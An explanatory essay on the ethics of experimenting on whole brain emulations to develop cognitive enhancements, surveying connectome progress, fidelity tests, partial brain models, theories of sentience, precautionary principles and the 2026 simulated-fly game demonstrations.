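# The ethics of experimenting on emulated minds to develop enhancements

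## What testing edits on emulated minds would involve

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology that would scan the brain of a person or an animal (the *original*), build a working model from the scan and run the model on a computer. An *emulation* is a model that reproduces the brain closely enough to behave, and perhaps feel, as the original does. Nobody has yet emulated the brain of a human or any other mammal, but the literature on the idea goes back at least to a technical roadmap that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published in 2008, and some of it discusses enhancement. A laboratory could edit an emulation directly, for instance to improve its memory, but it would have to test edits on emulated people or animals to learn which ones work. If those emulations have experiences, the tests are experiments on someone.

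### From a brain to running software

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a sequence that begins with a living brain. Researchers record its neurons' activity with implanted electrodes or fluorescent proteins that light up when a cell is active. Several models often fit these recordings equally well, so the researchers also switch chosen cells on or off and watch how the rest respond.

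The next step is to scan the brain, which destroys it. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

To turn the diagram into a running model, programmers give each neuron an equation. In a common simple form, the neuron adds up incoming current, leaks some of it away, and fires a pulse when the total reaches a threshold. More detailed equations also represent the separate ion channels in the cell's membrane. The equations contain many unknown numbers, such as the strength of each synapse (the contact between two neurons), and researchers adjust these until the model's activity matches the recordings. They then connect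 the model to a simulated or robotic body, which supplies sensory input and carries out movements.

Zanichelli and colleagues take from Sandberg and Bostrom a distinction between emulation and simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation does so by running the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. In their example, a language model trained on somebody's diary could write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. This distinction matters for testing edits because an edit changes the inner workings, such as how quickly a type of synapse recovers, and a model that only imitates behaviour has no such part to change.

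Some projects with similar-sounding aims would produce simulations rather than emulations. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, as well as doubts about the plan's usefulness and feasibility. Unless such a twin reproduces the mechanisms that generate the data, it is a simulation in the sense above.

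How much inner detail an emulation needs is an open question. Zanichelli and colleagues propose a minimum: a complete and verified connectome, roughly the whole body as well as the brain, diverse cell types, connections that grow and disappear with experience, neurons modelled in several compartments, interacting systems of chemical modulation, and time steps of microseconds or less. A model that met all of these requirements would only be a candidate emulation, and researchers would still need to measure its accuracy.

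Because an emulation is software, a laboratory could start it many times from the same saved state. Each running instance is a *copy*, and any experiences it has are its own from the moment it starts. An *edit* is a deliberate change to an emulation's structure or parameters. A *variant* is a copy that has received an edit, and a *failed variant* is one that the edit has damaged or distressed.

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, point out that with enough computing power an operator could run an emulation at almost any speed. In one day at the laboratory, a copy running at a hundred times normal speed would live through a hundred days of *subjective time*, which is time as the emulation experiences it. A trial that is short for the staff may therefore be very long for its subject.

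### Why an edit needs a trial

Edits would need trials because brain functions depend on one another, so an editor who changes one cannot easily predict the effects on the rest. Some evidence for this comes from a collaboration of 22 laboratories, which recorded over 600,000 neurons in 279 brain regions of 139 mice while the mice turned a steering wheel to move a shape on a screen. According to *Ανατροπή στη νευροεπιστήμη* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper ΤΑ ΝΕΑ, activity related to the decision appeared across the whole brain, including in regions that neuroscientists had linked only with movement. Such recordings show where activity accompanies a decision, but not which regions the decision needs. Still, they make it hard to identify a region that an editor could confidently alter without affecting decisions.

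Working memory, the ability to hold a few items in mind while using them, is a more direct case. Linssen and Koene discuss a gene called COMT, whose enzyme breaks down the signalling chemical dopamine in the prefrontal cortex. Researchers have associated one common version of the gene with better working memory, and higher dopamine availability with better memory performance. So an editor might try slowing the breakdown of dopamine in the emulation. But dopamine also has roles in movement and reward, and such chemicals can change how an entire circuit works. In Eve Marder's classic work on a lobster ganglion, as described in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант, a single network with fixed wiring behaved quite differently under different chemicals.

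Linssen and Koene note that hundreds of genetic loci each account for a tiny part of the differences in people's intelligence test scores, and they warn that individually subtle effects could interact strongly. An editor who had tested two edits separately would therefore not know what they would do together in the same brain.

Some people favour an *emulation-first strategy*, which means developing human emulations before other forms of transformative AI because emulations might be safer. These people would want to edit emulations because an unaltered copy of a person has that person's limits and faults, and a safer or more capable emulation would serve the strategy better.

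### Where the technology stands in late 2026

Complete wiring diagrams exist only for very small animals. A consortium published the brain of a female fruit fly in 2024, with about 140,000 neurons. On 8 June 2026 a team led from Harvard and Princeton published a map of a fly's brain joined to its nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, according to Business News This Week's *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and 'Spinal Cord'*. A map of the male fly's central nervous system followed on 3 September, with 166,700 neurons and 124 million synaptic connections. The team behind it cut the nervous system into 66 pieces and ran seven electron microscopes for a year, according to Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. Innovate UK calls it the first connectome of a full central nervous system with brain and cord intact,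 but the June map has at least an equal claim to be first. The next targets are two small fish, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

Mammals are much further off. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) puts the fly's brain at 0.0175 cubic millimetres, the mouse's at about 500 and the human's at about 1,200,000. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers had fully proofread only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in a human sample of about the same size.

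Estimates of the cost of a full mouse connectome have fallen quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, expected imaging to cost 200 to 300 million dollars and human proofreading a further 7 to 21 billion, with up to 17 years of work in all, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that the proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit that develops a rival method, put proofreading at over 95% of the total cost. By January 2026 Schons was arguing for an estimate of about 100 million dollars and five years.

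That lower figure is Schons's own and relies on three recent advances. Swelling the tissue to twenty times its normal size lets ordinary light microscopes replace electron microscopes. Protein "barcodes" from E11 Bio give each neuron a distinct colour, making it easier to follow. A Google tool called PATHFINDER proofreads about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour.

At that last rate, a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours. If those are hours of human work, they come to some 3,700 working years, a small fraction of Wellcome's 100,000. But at the lowest wage that Wellcome's figures imply, 70,000 dollars a year, proofreading alone would still cost about 260 million dollars, so Schons's total seems achievable only if the barcodes remove most of the remaining labour. Zimmer (2025) reported in the *New York Times* that the American government began a 100-million-dollar effort in 2016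 to scan one cubic millimetre of mouse brain. Schons's estimate would cover five hundred times that volume for the same money, so it is better read as a target than as a price. Even if the price held, a human brain at the same rate per cubic millimetre would cost around 240 billion dollars.

A connectome is also only the second step. The closest thing so far to a running model of a human brain dates from 2024, when researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics processors. Schons explains that much of the model was guesswork. The wiring came from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, at a resolution a million times coarser than the width of a cell, and each neuron had an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation ran at 1/120th of real speed. It was a feasibility test, since it did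 not reproduce the wiring of anyone's brain.

The public's idea of progress in emulating animals comes mostly from one virtual fly. On 7 March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced what it called the first multi-behaviour brain upload, with a video of the fly walking, grooming its head, turning toward a smell and eating. Троицкий вариант traces most of the demonstration to earlier work. The wiring is the 2024 map. Philip Shiu, now at Eon, and colleagues at Berkeley published the neuron model the same year. The models of the fly's vision and body are also earlier work by others. Eon's own contribution was to connect the brain and body models, so that signals from the body drive the brain model and the brain model's output moves the body.

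Shiu's model is deliberately simple, with the same threshold and time constants for every neuron. The strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* is *w* × *A*ᵢⱼ, where *A*ᵢⱼ is the number of synapses between them, positive if they excite and negative if they inhibit. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that *w* is a single number for the whole brain, which the researchers found by trial and error. The model still did surprisingly well. When the researchers switched on its sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. Of 164 predictions checked against real flies, 91% were right (84% excluding tests that used light to activate cells). Those predictions concern feeding and antennal grooming, however, and Троицкий вариант warns against reading the 91% as the accuracy of an emulated fly. It also looked for the 95%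 figure that had circulated, and found it in Eon's announcements but not in the Shiu paper.

The weakest point of the Eon fly is the join between brain and body. The map stops at the motor neurons, and nobody has traced those to the muscles, so Eon's engineers built the conversion from nerve pulses to joint forces themselves and partly trained it. Two and a half weeks after the video, Bingni Brunton's group at the University of Washington showed how misleading a trained join can be by wiring the connectome of a roundworm, which has 302 neurons, to a virtual fly's body through a small network trained on real fly walking. The result, which they named a digital sphinx, walked with realistic joint movements and coordination. By mid-October 2026 Eon had released technical notes and videos but no peer-reviewed paper. Mineault's view of all such projects is that nobody has uploaded a fly. He adds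 that the virtual brains are not conscious, which is a separate question.

All of these models leave out much that affects behaviour. A connectome lacks the measured strength of individual synapses, and the number of contacts is a crude substitute. Because it is a snapshot of one animal, it also lacks learning. It omits hormones, signalling chemicals such as dopamine, and states like hunger and sleep. Schons finds no existing brain model that has all the components he thinks necessary. The maps are still useful. In the fly's visual system, researchers held the measured wiring fixed, fitted the rest to a motion-detection task, and predicted neural activity that they had not used in the fitting. But the omissions rule out the kind of trial described here, because an edit that slows the breakdown of dopamine has nothing to act on in a model without dopamine.

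### How a laboratory might test fidelity

Linssen and Koene define *fidelity* as how closely the characteristics of the emulation correspond to those of the real person. They want tests at two levels, one of which is network dynamics. Tests at this level compare measures such as how often neurons fire, how the gaps between pulses vary, how synchronously neurons fire and how the network responds to a stimulus. These tests can expose faults in the software as well as in the scan. For example, a simulation whose time steps are too long can make neurons fire together when they should not.

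The other level is behaviour. Linssen and Koene suggest two standard memory tasks. In an N-back task, a person watches a sequence of letters and responds whenever the current one matches the letter *N* places earlier, so a larger *N* makes the task harder. In delayed matching, the person sees a figure and has to pick it out again after a pause. Other tests would cover language, planning, social understanding and private memories. The aim is for the emulation to match the original rather than to score highly, so a faithful emulation of a dyslexic person should be dyslexic too.

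Present scanning methods destroy the brain, so a laboratory must collect every test score it will need for comparison while the original person is alive. Linssen and Koene expect that becoming an emulation would itself change a person's desires and goals, and they see this as a reason to give the first tests immediately after the upload.

The digital sphinx shows that behaving correctly is not enough to establish a model's fidelity. Zanichelli and colleagues also ask for checks against neural recordings that were not used to fit the model, and for the right response when particular cells are switched on or off. Linssen and Koene concede that there is no agreed set of tests or passing score, and that even a comprehensive set of tests would be necessary but not sufficient to establish fidelity.

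An edit is supposed to change one thing about an emulated mind and leave everything else the same, so the natural comparison is between the edited variant and an unedited copy started from the same saved state. Even then, a fault in the emulation can make an edit look like an enhancement. If the emulation models dopamine slightly wrongly, and the unedited copy's memory is worse than the original brain's as a result, an edit that raises the memory score may only be correcting the error.

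### Two hundred candidate edits

Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory has overcome these obstacles. It has a single saved state of one volunteer's emulation and a list of 200 candidate edits, each meant to enlarge working memory. One edit slows the breakdown of dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, and another strengthens the connections through which groups of neurons there keep each other active. For each candidate, the staff would start a copy, apply the edit, and give both the edited copy and an unedited one the N-back task and a wider set of tests.

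Trying every edit once would require at least 200 variants, and trying every pair, in case edits interact, would require another 19,900. The staff have reasons for each edit on the list but cannot predict which ones will do harm. Each variant would start with the volunteer's memories up to the scan and live, in its own subjective time, for as long as the laboratory kept it running.

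## Testing on partial brain models and judging whether they can suffer

The laboratory with 200 candidate edits would avoid most of its ethical problems if it could test them on something that feels nothing. *Sentience* is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, and a sentient being has *moral status*, meaning that it matters morally for its own sake. A *partial model* simulates part of a brain, or a whole brain with some functions deliberately left out. Researchers might learn what an edit does from such a model without making anyone suffer. But the functions a laboratory would remove to prevent suffering are often ones that an enhancement has to work with.

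### What each kind of partial model could test

The smallest kind of partial brain model is an isolated circuit, such as a few thousand neurons from the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and working memory. Groups of neurons there seem to hold an item in mind by exciting one another, so that they keep firing after the stimulus has gone. In a very simple mathematical model, a group's activity *r* follows τ d*r*/d*t* = −*r* + *wr*, where τ is the time the activity would take to fade without mutual excitation and *w* is the strength of that excitation. Solving the equation gives a fading time of τ/(1 − *w*).

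In an invented example, a memory circuit with a time constant τ of 0.1 seconds and a feedback strength *w* of 0.9 holds its activity for about one second. An edit that adds 0.06 to *w* lengthens this to 2.5 seconds. Two such edits bring *w* to 1.02, and the activity grows instead of fading, somewhat as it does at the start of an epileptic seizure. Testing an isolated circuit could therefore catch edits that go too far, including pairs that are harmless separately, but testing it could not show whether a longer-lasting memory is a better one. In the N-back task, a person also has to drop old letters and let new ones in, and regions outside the circuit help to control that, so somebody with the edit might get stuck on an old letter.

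The laboratory could instead simulate the whole prefrontal cortex and feed it recordings of the signals it normally receives from the rest of the brain. This would suit the edit that slows the breakdown of dopamine, since the recordings would include the dopamine arriving from the midbrain. But the prefrontal cortex also sends signals back to the cells that release dopamine, and a recording cannot respond to them. Once the edit changes the region's output, the recorded inputs no longer match what the rest of the brain would send, and the test becomes less informative with every second. Present methods capture only a small fraction of a living person's neurons, so a complete set of recordings would probably have to come from a full emulation performing the task. One run of that emulation could supply all 200 tests, so the laboratory would not need a full emulation for each test, but the emulated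 mind might feel what happens during that run.

A more ambitious option is to emulate a whole brain without the systems that produce pain. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, the neuroscientist and philosopher Anders Sandberg proposes "virtual painkillers". The programmer would leave out the signals that correspond to pain, which no real drug can do so cleanly. The article objects that this assumes pain is an animal's only source of suffering, and that an emulation without pain could still be frightened, bored or lonely.

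Removing fear and distress as well would undermine any test of judgment. Some patients with damage to the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex keep normal intelligence scores but make ruinous decisions about money and relationships. The neurologist Antonio Damasio attributes this to the loss of the feelings that normally mark an option as bad. A variant without distress might make similar mistakes, and the staff could not tell whether the edit or the missing emotions had caused them. Leaving out the brainstem systems that keep a brain awake would be safer still, but the result would resemble a patient in a coma. The staff could check whether an edit makes its neurons fire too synchronously, but they could not test its memory.

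Finally, a laboratory could train a statistical model to predict recorded brain activity. Of all the options, this one gives the least reason to think it can feel anything. But because the model only imitates brain activity, it has no parts corresponding to the brain's that researchers could edit. It could predict the effects of an edit only if researchers had already trained it on recordings from edited brains, so somebody would have to undergo the edits first. It would be useful for screening, since a model that had learned which patterns of activity go with good memory scores could grade the output of a simulated brain region.

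Suppose, again with invented numbers, that circuit tests eliminate 110 of the 200 edits and regional tests eliminate another 50. The remaining 40, including any that turn out to work, would still need trials in a whole, awake brain with its emotions intact.

### Theories of sentience

Whether even the early tests are harmless depends on what it takes to be sentient. Functionalists hold that a state is a pain because of what causes it, how it changes other mental states and what it leads someone to do. A faithful emulation would have states with the same causes and effects, so on this view it would feel what the original feels. The philosopher David Chalmers supports functionalism by imagining surgeons who replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond exactly as the neurons did. She would go on acting and talking as before, so if her experience faded along the way, she would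 be unable to notice or mention it, which Chalmers finds implausible.

Functionalists disagree about which functions matter for consciousness, so they would judge partial models differently. On global workspace theory, a state becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once. A prefrontal cortex on its own has nothing to broadcast to, so on this theory it would feel nothing. Higher-order theories require a system to represent its own mental states. Many of their supporters place this ability in the prefrontal cortex, so the same model is more worrying on their view. Recurrent processing theory requires only loops of activity within sensory areas, so a modest model of the visual cortex might have experiences, though perhaps none that feel good or bad.

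Other theories imply that no emulation on ordinary computers could feel anything. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi began to develop in 2004, identifies consciousness with a physical property measured by a quantity called Φ. A system's present state constrains its past and future states, and Φ is the amount of that constraint lost when the system is divided at its weakest point. Φ depends on the machine's physical wiring. Each transistor in an ordinary processor interacts with only a few others, so supporters of the theory conclude that Φ stays very low on such a processor however detailed the brain it simulates. The same emulation could be conscious on chips with physical connections like a brain's.

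If a full human emulation ran on chips with a low enough Φ, the measure of consciousness in integrated information theory, a laboratory that trusted the theory could treat the emulation as an object. That would be risky, because the theory is contested. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed in 2014 that a large, regular grid of simple logic gates would have a very high Φ, and Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Most people would count that against the theory.

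Biological views tie experience to living tissue or to particular features of it. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) discusses an argument by the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, who considers whether consciousness arises from the way neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms. If it does, a conscious emulation would need to copy the brain in far more detail than proponents of emulation suppose, perhaps below the level of the neuron. This version allows that a more detailed emulation might be sentient. Stricter versions hold that metabolism itself is essential, so no software could be sentient.

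Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* warns that people tend to conflate intelligence and consciousness, partly because they define both by the human example. The warning applies well to chatbots. The case for sentient emulations depends much less on intelligence, because it starts from copying the mechanisms that produce feeling in the original brain.

Researchers have no agreed way to choose among these theories. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026) lists ten features that might be essential to consciousness and argues against attempts to show that they are essential through introspection or conceptual analysis. Some researchers therefore use checklists. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues published the best-known one for AI in 2023, with 14 properties drawn from several scientific theories. The more of these properties a system has, the stronger the case that it is conscious.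 A checklist suits partial models in that staff can inspect the whole design. But this one assumes that running the right computations is enough for consciousness, so it cannot help anyone who doubts that. It also doesn't specify how many properties are enough, and a simulated brain region would have some and lack others.

The checklists that scientists use for animals rely more on behaviour, such as whether an injured animal seeks out painkillers or will put up with pain to get food. A brain region without a body can't do either. Behaviour is also easy to misread in a simulation that does have a body. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes how Eon's virtual fly at first seemed to walk towards food because its sugar-sensing neurons had fired. On closer inspection, Eon's team appeared to be directly stimulating a neuron called P9, which makes a fly walk forward.

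In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg suggests that researchers may have to build a human emulation and ask it whether it feels conscious and whether it is in pain. Its answer would be some evidence, because the same chain of causes would produce it as in the original brain. An integrated information theorist would reply that this chain would produce the same words whether or not the emulation felt anything.

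Self-reports are a poor test of whether a partial brain model can suffer. A model of the visual cortex has no language, so its silence is no evidence that it feels nothing. A model with language but without the regions that monitor the body might deny distress that it has, much as some stroke patients deny that an arm is paralysed. A model of the speech areas alone might produce the sentence "I am in pain" without feeling any, because its wiring preserves the original person's habits of speech. Editing a model can also change what it reports without changing what it feels.

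### Rules for acting under doubt

Laboratories have to decide how to treat emulations before anyone settles these disputes. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy: researchers should assume that an emulation has the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly, unless they have evidence to the contrary. For example, if a laboratory may not pinch a real rat's tail without good reason, it may not pinch an emulated rat's tail without good reason either. Sandberg told Ars Technica that contrary evidence would include internal electrical activity that looks unlike a real animal's. Activity resembling an epileptic seizure would also suggest there was no consciousness, he said, but a model that could have a seizure was already getting close to something worrying.

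An emulation of a whole brain can be treated like the animal or person it models, but a partial model has no obvious counterpart. Neuroscientists keep slices of rodent brain alive in dishes and do not usually think a slice has welfare of its own. By analogy, a simulated circuit would need no protection. But an emulated whole brain without pain systems would be more like an animal or person with an unusual injury, and people's inability to feel pain is not generally thought to make it acceptable to experiment on them.

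In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025), the philosopher Jonathan Birch replaces the question of whether a system is sentient with a choice among three labels: sentience candidate, investigation priority, or neither. A sentience candidate is a system for which the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore. It calls for precautions proportionate to the risk. An investigation priority falls short of that standard but deserves urgent research. Birch does not think scientists alone should decide which precautions are proportionate, and he has told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that he is enthusiastic about citizens' assemblies.

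In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, Jonathan Birch calls emulating an animal's nervous system the most obvious route to sentient AI. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *The edge of sentience in AI*, a blog's summary of his book, the subject became real for him when someone loaded a model of a roundworm's nervous system into a Lego robot, which then behaved like a worm. He classes the living worm as an investigation priority, not a sentience candidate. Under his scheme, a human emulation with its brainstem and emotions intact would surely be a candidate, while a simulated brain region could be treated with less caution.

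Jeff Sebo, another philosopher, prefers an expected-value principle, on which we multiply the probability that a being is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were, and treat the product as its actual value. As an invented example, suppose that a whole emulation has a 50% chance of being sentient, that a simulated region has a 2% chance, and that the region's suffering would matter a tenth as much. Suppose also that every trial goes badly, and that a bad trial on a sentient whole emulation causes one unit of harm. Testing 200 edits on whole emulations then causes 100 units of expected harm. If researchers first screen the edits on the region and 40 pass, the screening causes 0.4 units and testing those 40 on whole emulations causes another 20. Screening therefore reduces the expected harm by about four-fifths.

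But partial models take little computing power to run, and a laboratory might use the region to test all 19,900 pairs of edits. That would add 39.8 units, almost twice the total for the 40 whole-brain trials. A small chance of sentience does not justify unlimited tests, and a laboratory could overlook this if it took Birch's label "not a candidate" to settle the question. The calculation's weakness is that nobody knows how to estimate the 2% chance of sentience. At 0.2%, the pairs would add only about four units.

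Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, opposes running the trials at all. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* quotes his 2003 argument, in which he asks readers to imagine scientists who want to engineer infants with cognitive and emotional deficits to study their development. No ethics committee would approve this. Metzinger argues that the first conscious machines could be like those infants, experiencing their own deficits with no political lobby to represent them. In 2021 he called for a moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so.

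His comparison fits failed variants uncomfortably well, since the laboratory would be altering minds knowing that some alterations will do damage. Chomanski, like several other authors, adds that the problem is urgent because researchers who cannot tell when a system is conscious will not know that they should stop. He contrasts Metzinger's ban with the milder safeguards that the philosopher John Basl prefers. An article in The Next Web (2019) proposed one such safeguard, oversight committees like those that review experiments on animals and on human neural tissue. It noted that protections for research subjects had previously come only after scandals.

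A moratorium would also stop some of the research that might settle whether software can suffer. Sandberg told Live Science that he does not expect reasoning alone to answer that question, and said, "We have to build these systems." That is a good argument for building a few emulations with great care, but it does not justify building 200 edited ones.

### Whether precaution protects too much

In MercatorNet's *What if software could suffer?*, the editor Michael Cook argues that if respect should be proportional to consciousness, as the philosophers Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer contend, people will end up granting enforceable rights to software. He considers this result absurd, and thinks it refutes the approach and gives reason to doubt the idea of animal rights it starts from.

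Cook's argument persuades only readers who already find the conclusion absurd, and he gives no reason why a faithful copy of a suffering brain could not suffer. Sandberg's principle gives an emulated rat the same protection as a real rat, and an emulated insect almost none. It gives no rights to software that doesn't copy an animal, such as a spreadsheet.

A better objection is that strict rules for emulations could harm living animals, which emulation is partly meant to spare. If a committee demanded the same justification for an experiment on a simulated rat as for one on a real rat, scientists would have less reason to switch, and more animals that almost certainly can suffer would do so to protect software that may not be able to. But many precautions are easier to take in software. A programmer can leave out pain signals and stop a simulation as soon as a warning sign appears. Some precautions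 would defeat the purpose of the test, as removing distress would in a test of judgment. In those cases, the principle of proportionality doesn't settle the question, and the committee has to weigh the harm.

Caution about attributing suffering can also lead to mistakes. Birch notes that doctors in the 1980s still commonly operated on newborn babies without anaesthetic. When scientists looked for evidence, they found the practice indefensible, and it changed. Doctors had been confident in it even though babies are far more like them than a simulated brain region is.

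### Brain organoids

Biologists already face a version of this problem with brain organoids, small clusters of human neural tissue grown from stem cells to study development and disease. In *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, Birch (2024) thinks scepticism about present organoids is appropriate because they lack a functioning brainstem, as do brain-dead people, who everyone agrees are not sentient. He nonetheless sees troubling early warning signs and thinks research could create sentient organoids in the near future.

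A laboratory that simulates an isolated circuit could find the brainstem argument reassuring. The argument is much weaker for a simulated region with recorded inputs, because the recordings can include the signals the brainstem would have sent. A simulated prefrontal cortex, for example, could receive the arousal signals of an alert person even though no brainstem is simulated. If organoids are discounted because nothing keeps them awake, that reason applies less to a region receiving such signals.

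McKeown (2023), in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*, describes a dilemma that the laboratory would also face. To learn which organoids can suffer, scientists would have to create some that do, but if they refuse, they may cause suffering without knowing it. He compares this to a blindfolded child trying to pin a tail on a picture of a donkey. McKeown rejects the option of deliberately creating consciousness to find the threshold and then staying below it, because some research needs to cross the threshold. Scientists who study stress-related illness may have to induce stress. The most useful models, which are also the most likely to feel something, will be assembloids, in which several kinds of organoid work together and may receive sensory input.

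He concludes that researchers should continue and accept the risk. He calls this position non-ideal and acknowledges that critics could accuse him of speciesism, but defends it by citing the need for treatments for human disease. A laboratory that wants to enlarge healthy people's working memory cannot use that defence as it stands. His observation about models still applies, since the simulations that best predict an edit's effects on judgment will also be the ones most capable of suffering.

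Chomanski notes that organoids, unlike emulations, may escape Mandelbaum's objection because they consist of living neurons with real chemistry. Someone who holds a biological view of consciousness should therefore worry more about organoids than about emulations, while a functionalist might worry about both.

### The fly games of September 2026

The rules had a small public test within three days of the release of the male fly's connectome, when Alex Wormuth, a software engineer, connected a simulation of it to the shooting game Doom. Each frame of the game stimulates the model's sensory neurons, and his program turns the resulting activity into button presses. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine cells as reinforcement, according to a post by Wormuth that TechSpot quotes. Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026), a reprinted New York Times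 report, says the signal follows a kill instead. *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Qubit, agrees with Wormuth's post.

Wormuth then gave a simulated fly 100 dollars to trade bitcoin. A gain activated 15 reward neurons, and a loss activated two neurons for unpleasant stimuli. Other people put simulated flies into Minecraft, Super Mario and a driving simulation. Some onlookers were uneasy, and one Reddit user compared the games to torture. Qubit reports that another person felt sorry for the flies and built them a heaven of flowering meadows and endless fruit trees.

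Mineault answers that the demonstrations torment no fly because they do not recreate one. Most of those whose code he could find do not run a full loop from sensation through the connectome to movement. The developer of a fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber said that it had overtrained on one track and failed on others, so it was making little use of what it saw. In other projects, a separate trained program accounts for most of the performance, or the training changes the connectome itself. Even a cleaner simulation would have the gaps that all current connectome models share. Qubit similarly notes that developers invent the rules for turning a game into sensation and neural activity into movement.

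These facts show that the games are not evidence that the virtual fly feels anything. They do not quite establish Mineault's flat claim that the virtual brains are not conscious, since a crude model of a fly might in principle have crude experiences. The Doom fly's poor play gives that claim some further support. The fly still played badly after thousands of rounds, so the supposed punishment seems to have changed little. On a functionalist view, a signal that hardly affects what a system does next does not play the role of pain.

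Under Sandberg's principle the players did nothing wrong. The models leave out so much that nobody should expect their activity to match a living fly's, and a mismatch is the kind of contrary evidence his principle allows for. Even without that evidence, the principle would protect a simulated fly only as much as a real one, and laboratories may do almost anything to fruit flies. Birch's scheme gives a similar result. A faithful emulation of a fly would have a claim to whatever label the living insect deserves, but these models have a much weaker claim, and proportionality could require at most some research before anyone builds a more faithful model.

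The expected harm depends on how many people play. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is one chance in 100,000 that a simulated fly feels its punishment as a real fly would, and that players worldwide run a million punishing rounds. The expected harm then equals ten real flies each receiving one punishment, which is trivial compared with the shocks that scientists give flies in ordinary learning experiments. Metzinger's moratorium would probably not apply either, because nobody playing Doom was trying to create consciousness or had good reason to expect it.

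Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, accepts that the simulated fly is unlikely to be sentient but is still troubled by the lack of respect shown to it. The map came from a living animal, and he asks what people will do with one from a cat or a human baby. He also thinks there is a small chance that future sentient software will descend from models like this one. He says it would be absurd to stop the games, given how many real flies science has used, but he would like people to begin practising gratitude in small ways. His argument assumes that habits formed with simulated flies will carry over to simulated babies, and he offers no evidence for this. Still, it covers a case that the other rules miss, in which nobody has been harmed yet but people are learning how to treat later models.

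Mineault's reasons for thinking that the fly feels nothing will also weaken with time. To turn a connectome into an emulation, neuroscientists must add what the present models leave out, and each addition removes one of those reasons.

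## Testing on emulated animals

The 40 edits left after the tests on partial models would need trials in a whole, awake brain, and the laboratory could test them on an emulated animal before an emulated person. Drug developers already test on animals first, and ruining an emulated mouse's memory seems a smaller harm than ruining an emulated person's. The laboratory would still have to decide what it may do to the mouse and how far results in mice apply to people.

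### The argument from the living mouse

Sandberg has two separate arguments for his principle of analogy, which gives an emulated animal the same protection as its original. The first is precautionary. According to IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), a summary of a talk he gave in Oxford, an experiment that is too painful for a living animal may also be too painful for an emulated one, and since nobody can know, it is better to be safe. The second concerns the experimenter. In his 2014 paper, which Live Science quotes, Sandberg wrote that if pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, "the same cruel impulse is present" when someone pinches an emulated mouse's tail.

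The argument about cruelty would hold even if the emulated mouse felt nothing. Sloat's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One* quotes Sandberg describing a similar view, that animals do not matter morally in themselves and people's duties towards them are really duties towards humanity. But the argument gives laboratory animals little protection, because a technician who injures a mouse to test a drug is not usually acting on a cruel impulse, and neither is an engineer who edits an emulated mouse to see whether its memory improves. The case for protecting the emulated mouse therefore depends mainly on the chance that it suffers, and theories of sentience disagree about that.

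The analogy also carries over the faults of present practice. Chomanski points out that the main American law on animal research, the Animal Welfare Act, excludes rats and mice, the species that laboratories use most. If emulated mice had the same legal status as living ones, that law would not protect them, although laboratories with federal health funding must follow separate rules that do cover mice. Anyone who thinks people treat living mice badly should regard Sandberg's principle as a minimum.

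Emulating animals would also require killing real ones. Sandberg expects the first attempts to use animals with well-understood nervous systems, such as pond snails and fruit flies, and later ones to use vertebrates such as mice. Sloat reports that he told a conference, "We don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses." Technicians would kill and scan a living mouse to make each emulated one. Many others would die while engineers perfected the method, and Sloat asks whether that is worthwhile when the work may lead to nothing.

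The number of these deaths depends little on how many experiments are run, because a good scan can supply any number of copies. The more experiments on living mice the copies replace, the easier the scan is to justify. But the memory laboratory's copies would replace hardly any, since nobody is using living mice to find edits for emulated people. If the laboratory scanned mice for that purpose alone, it would increase the number that die in research.

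### Replacement, reduction and refinement

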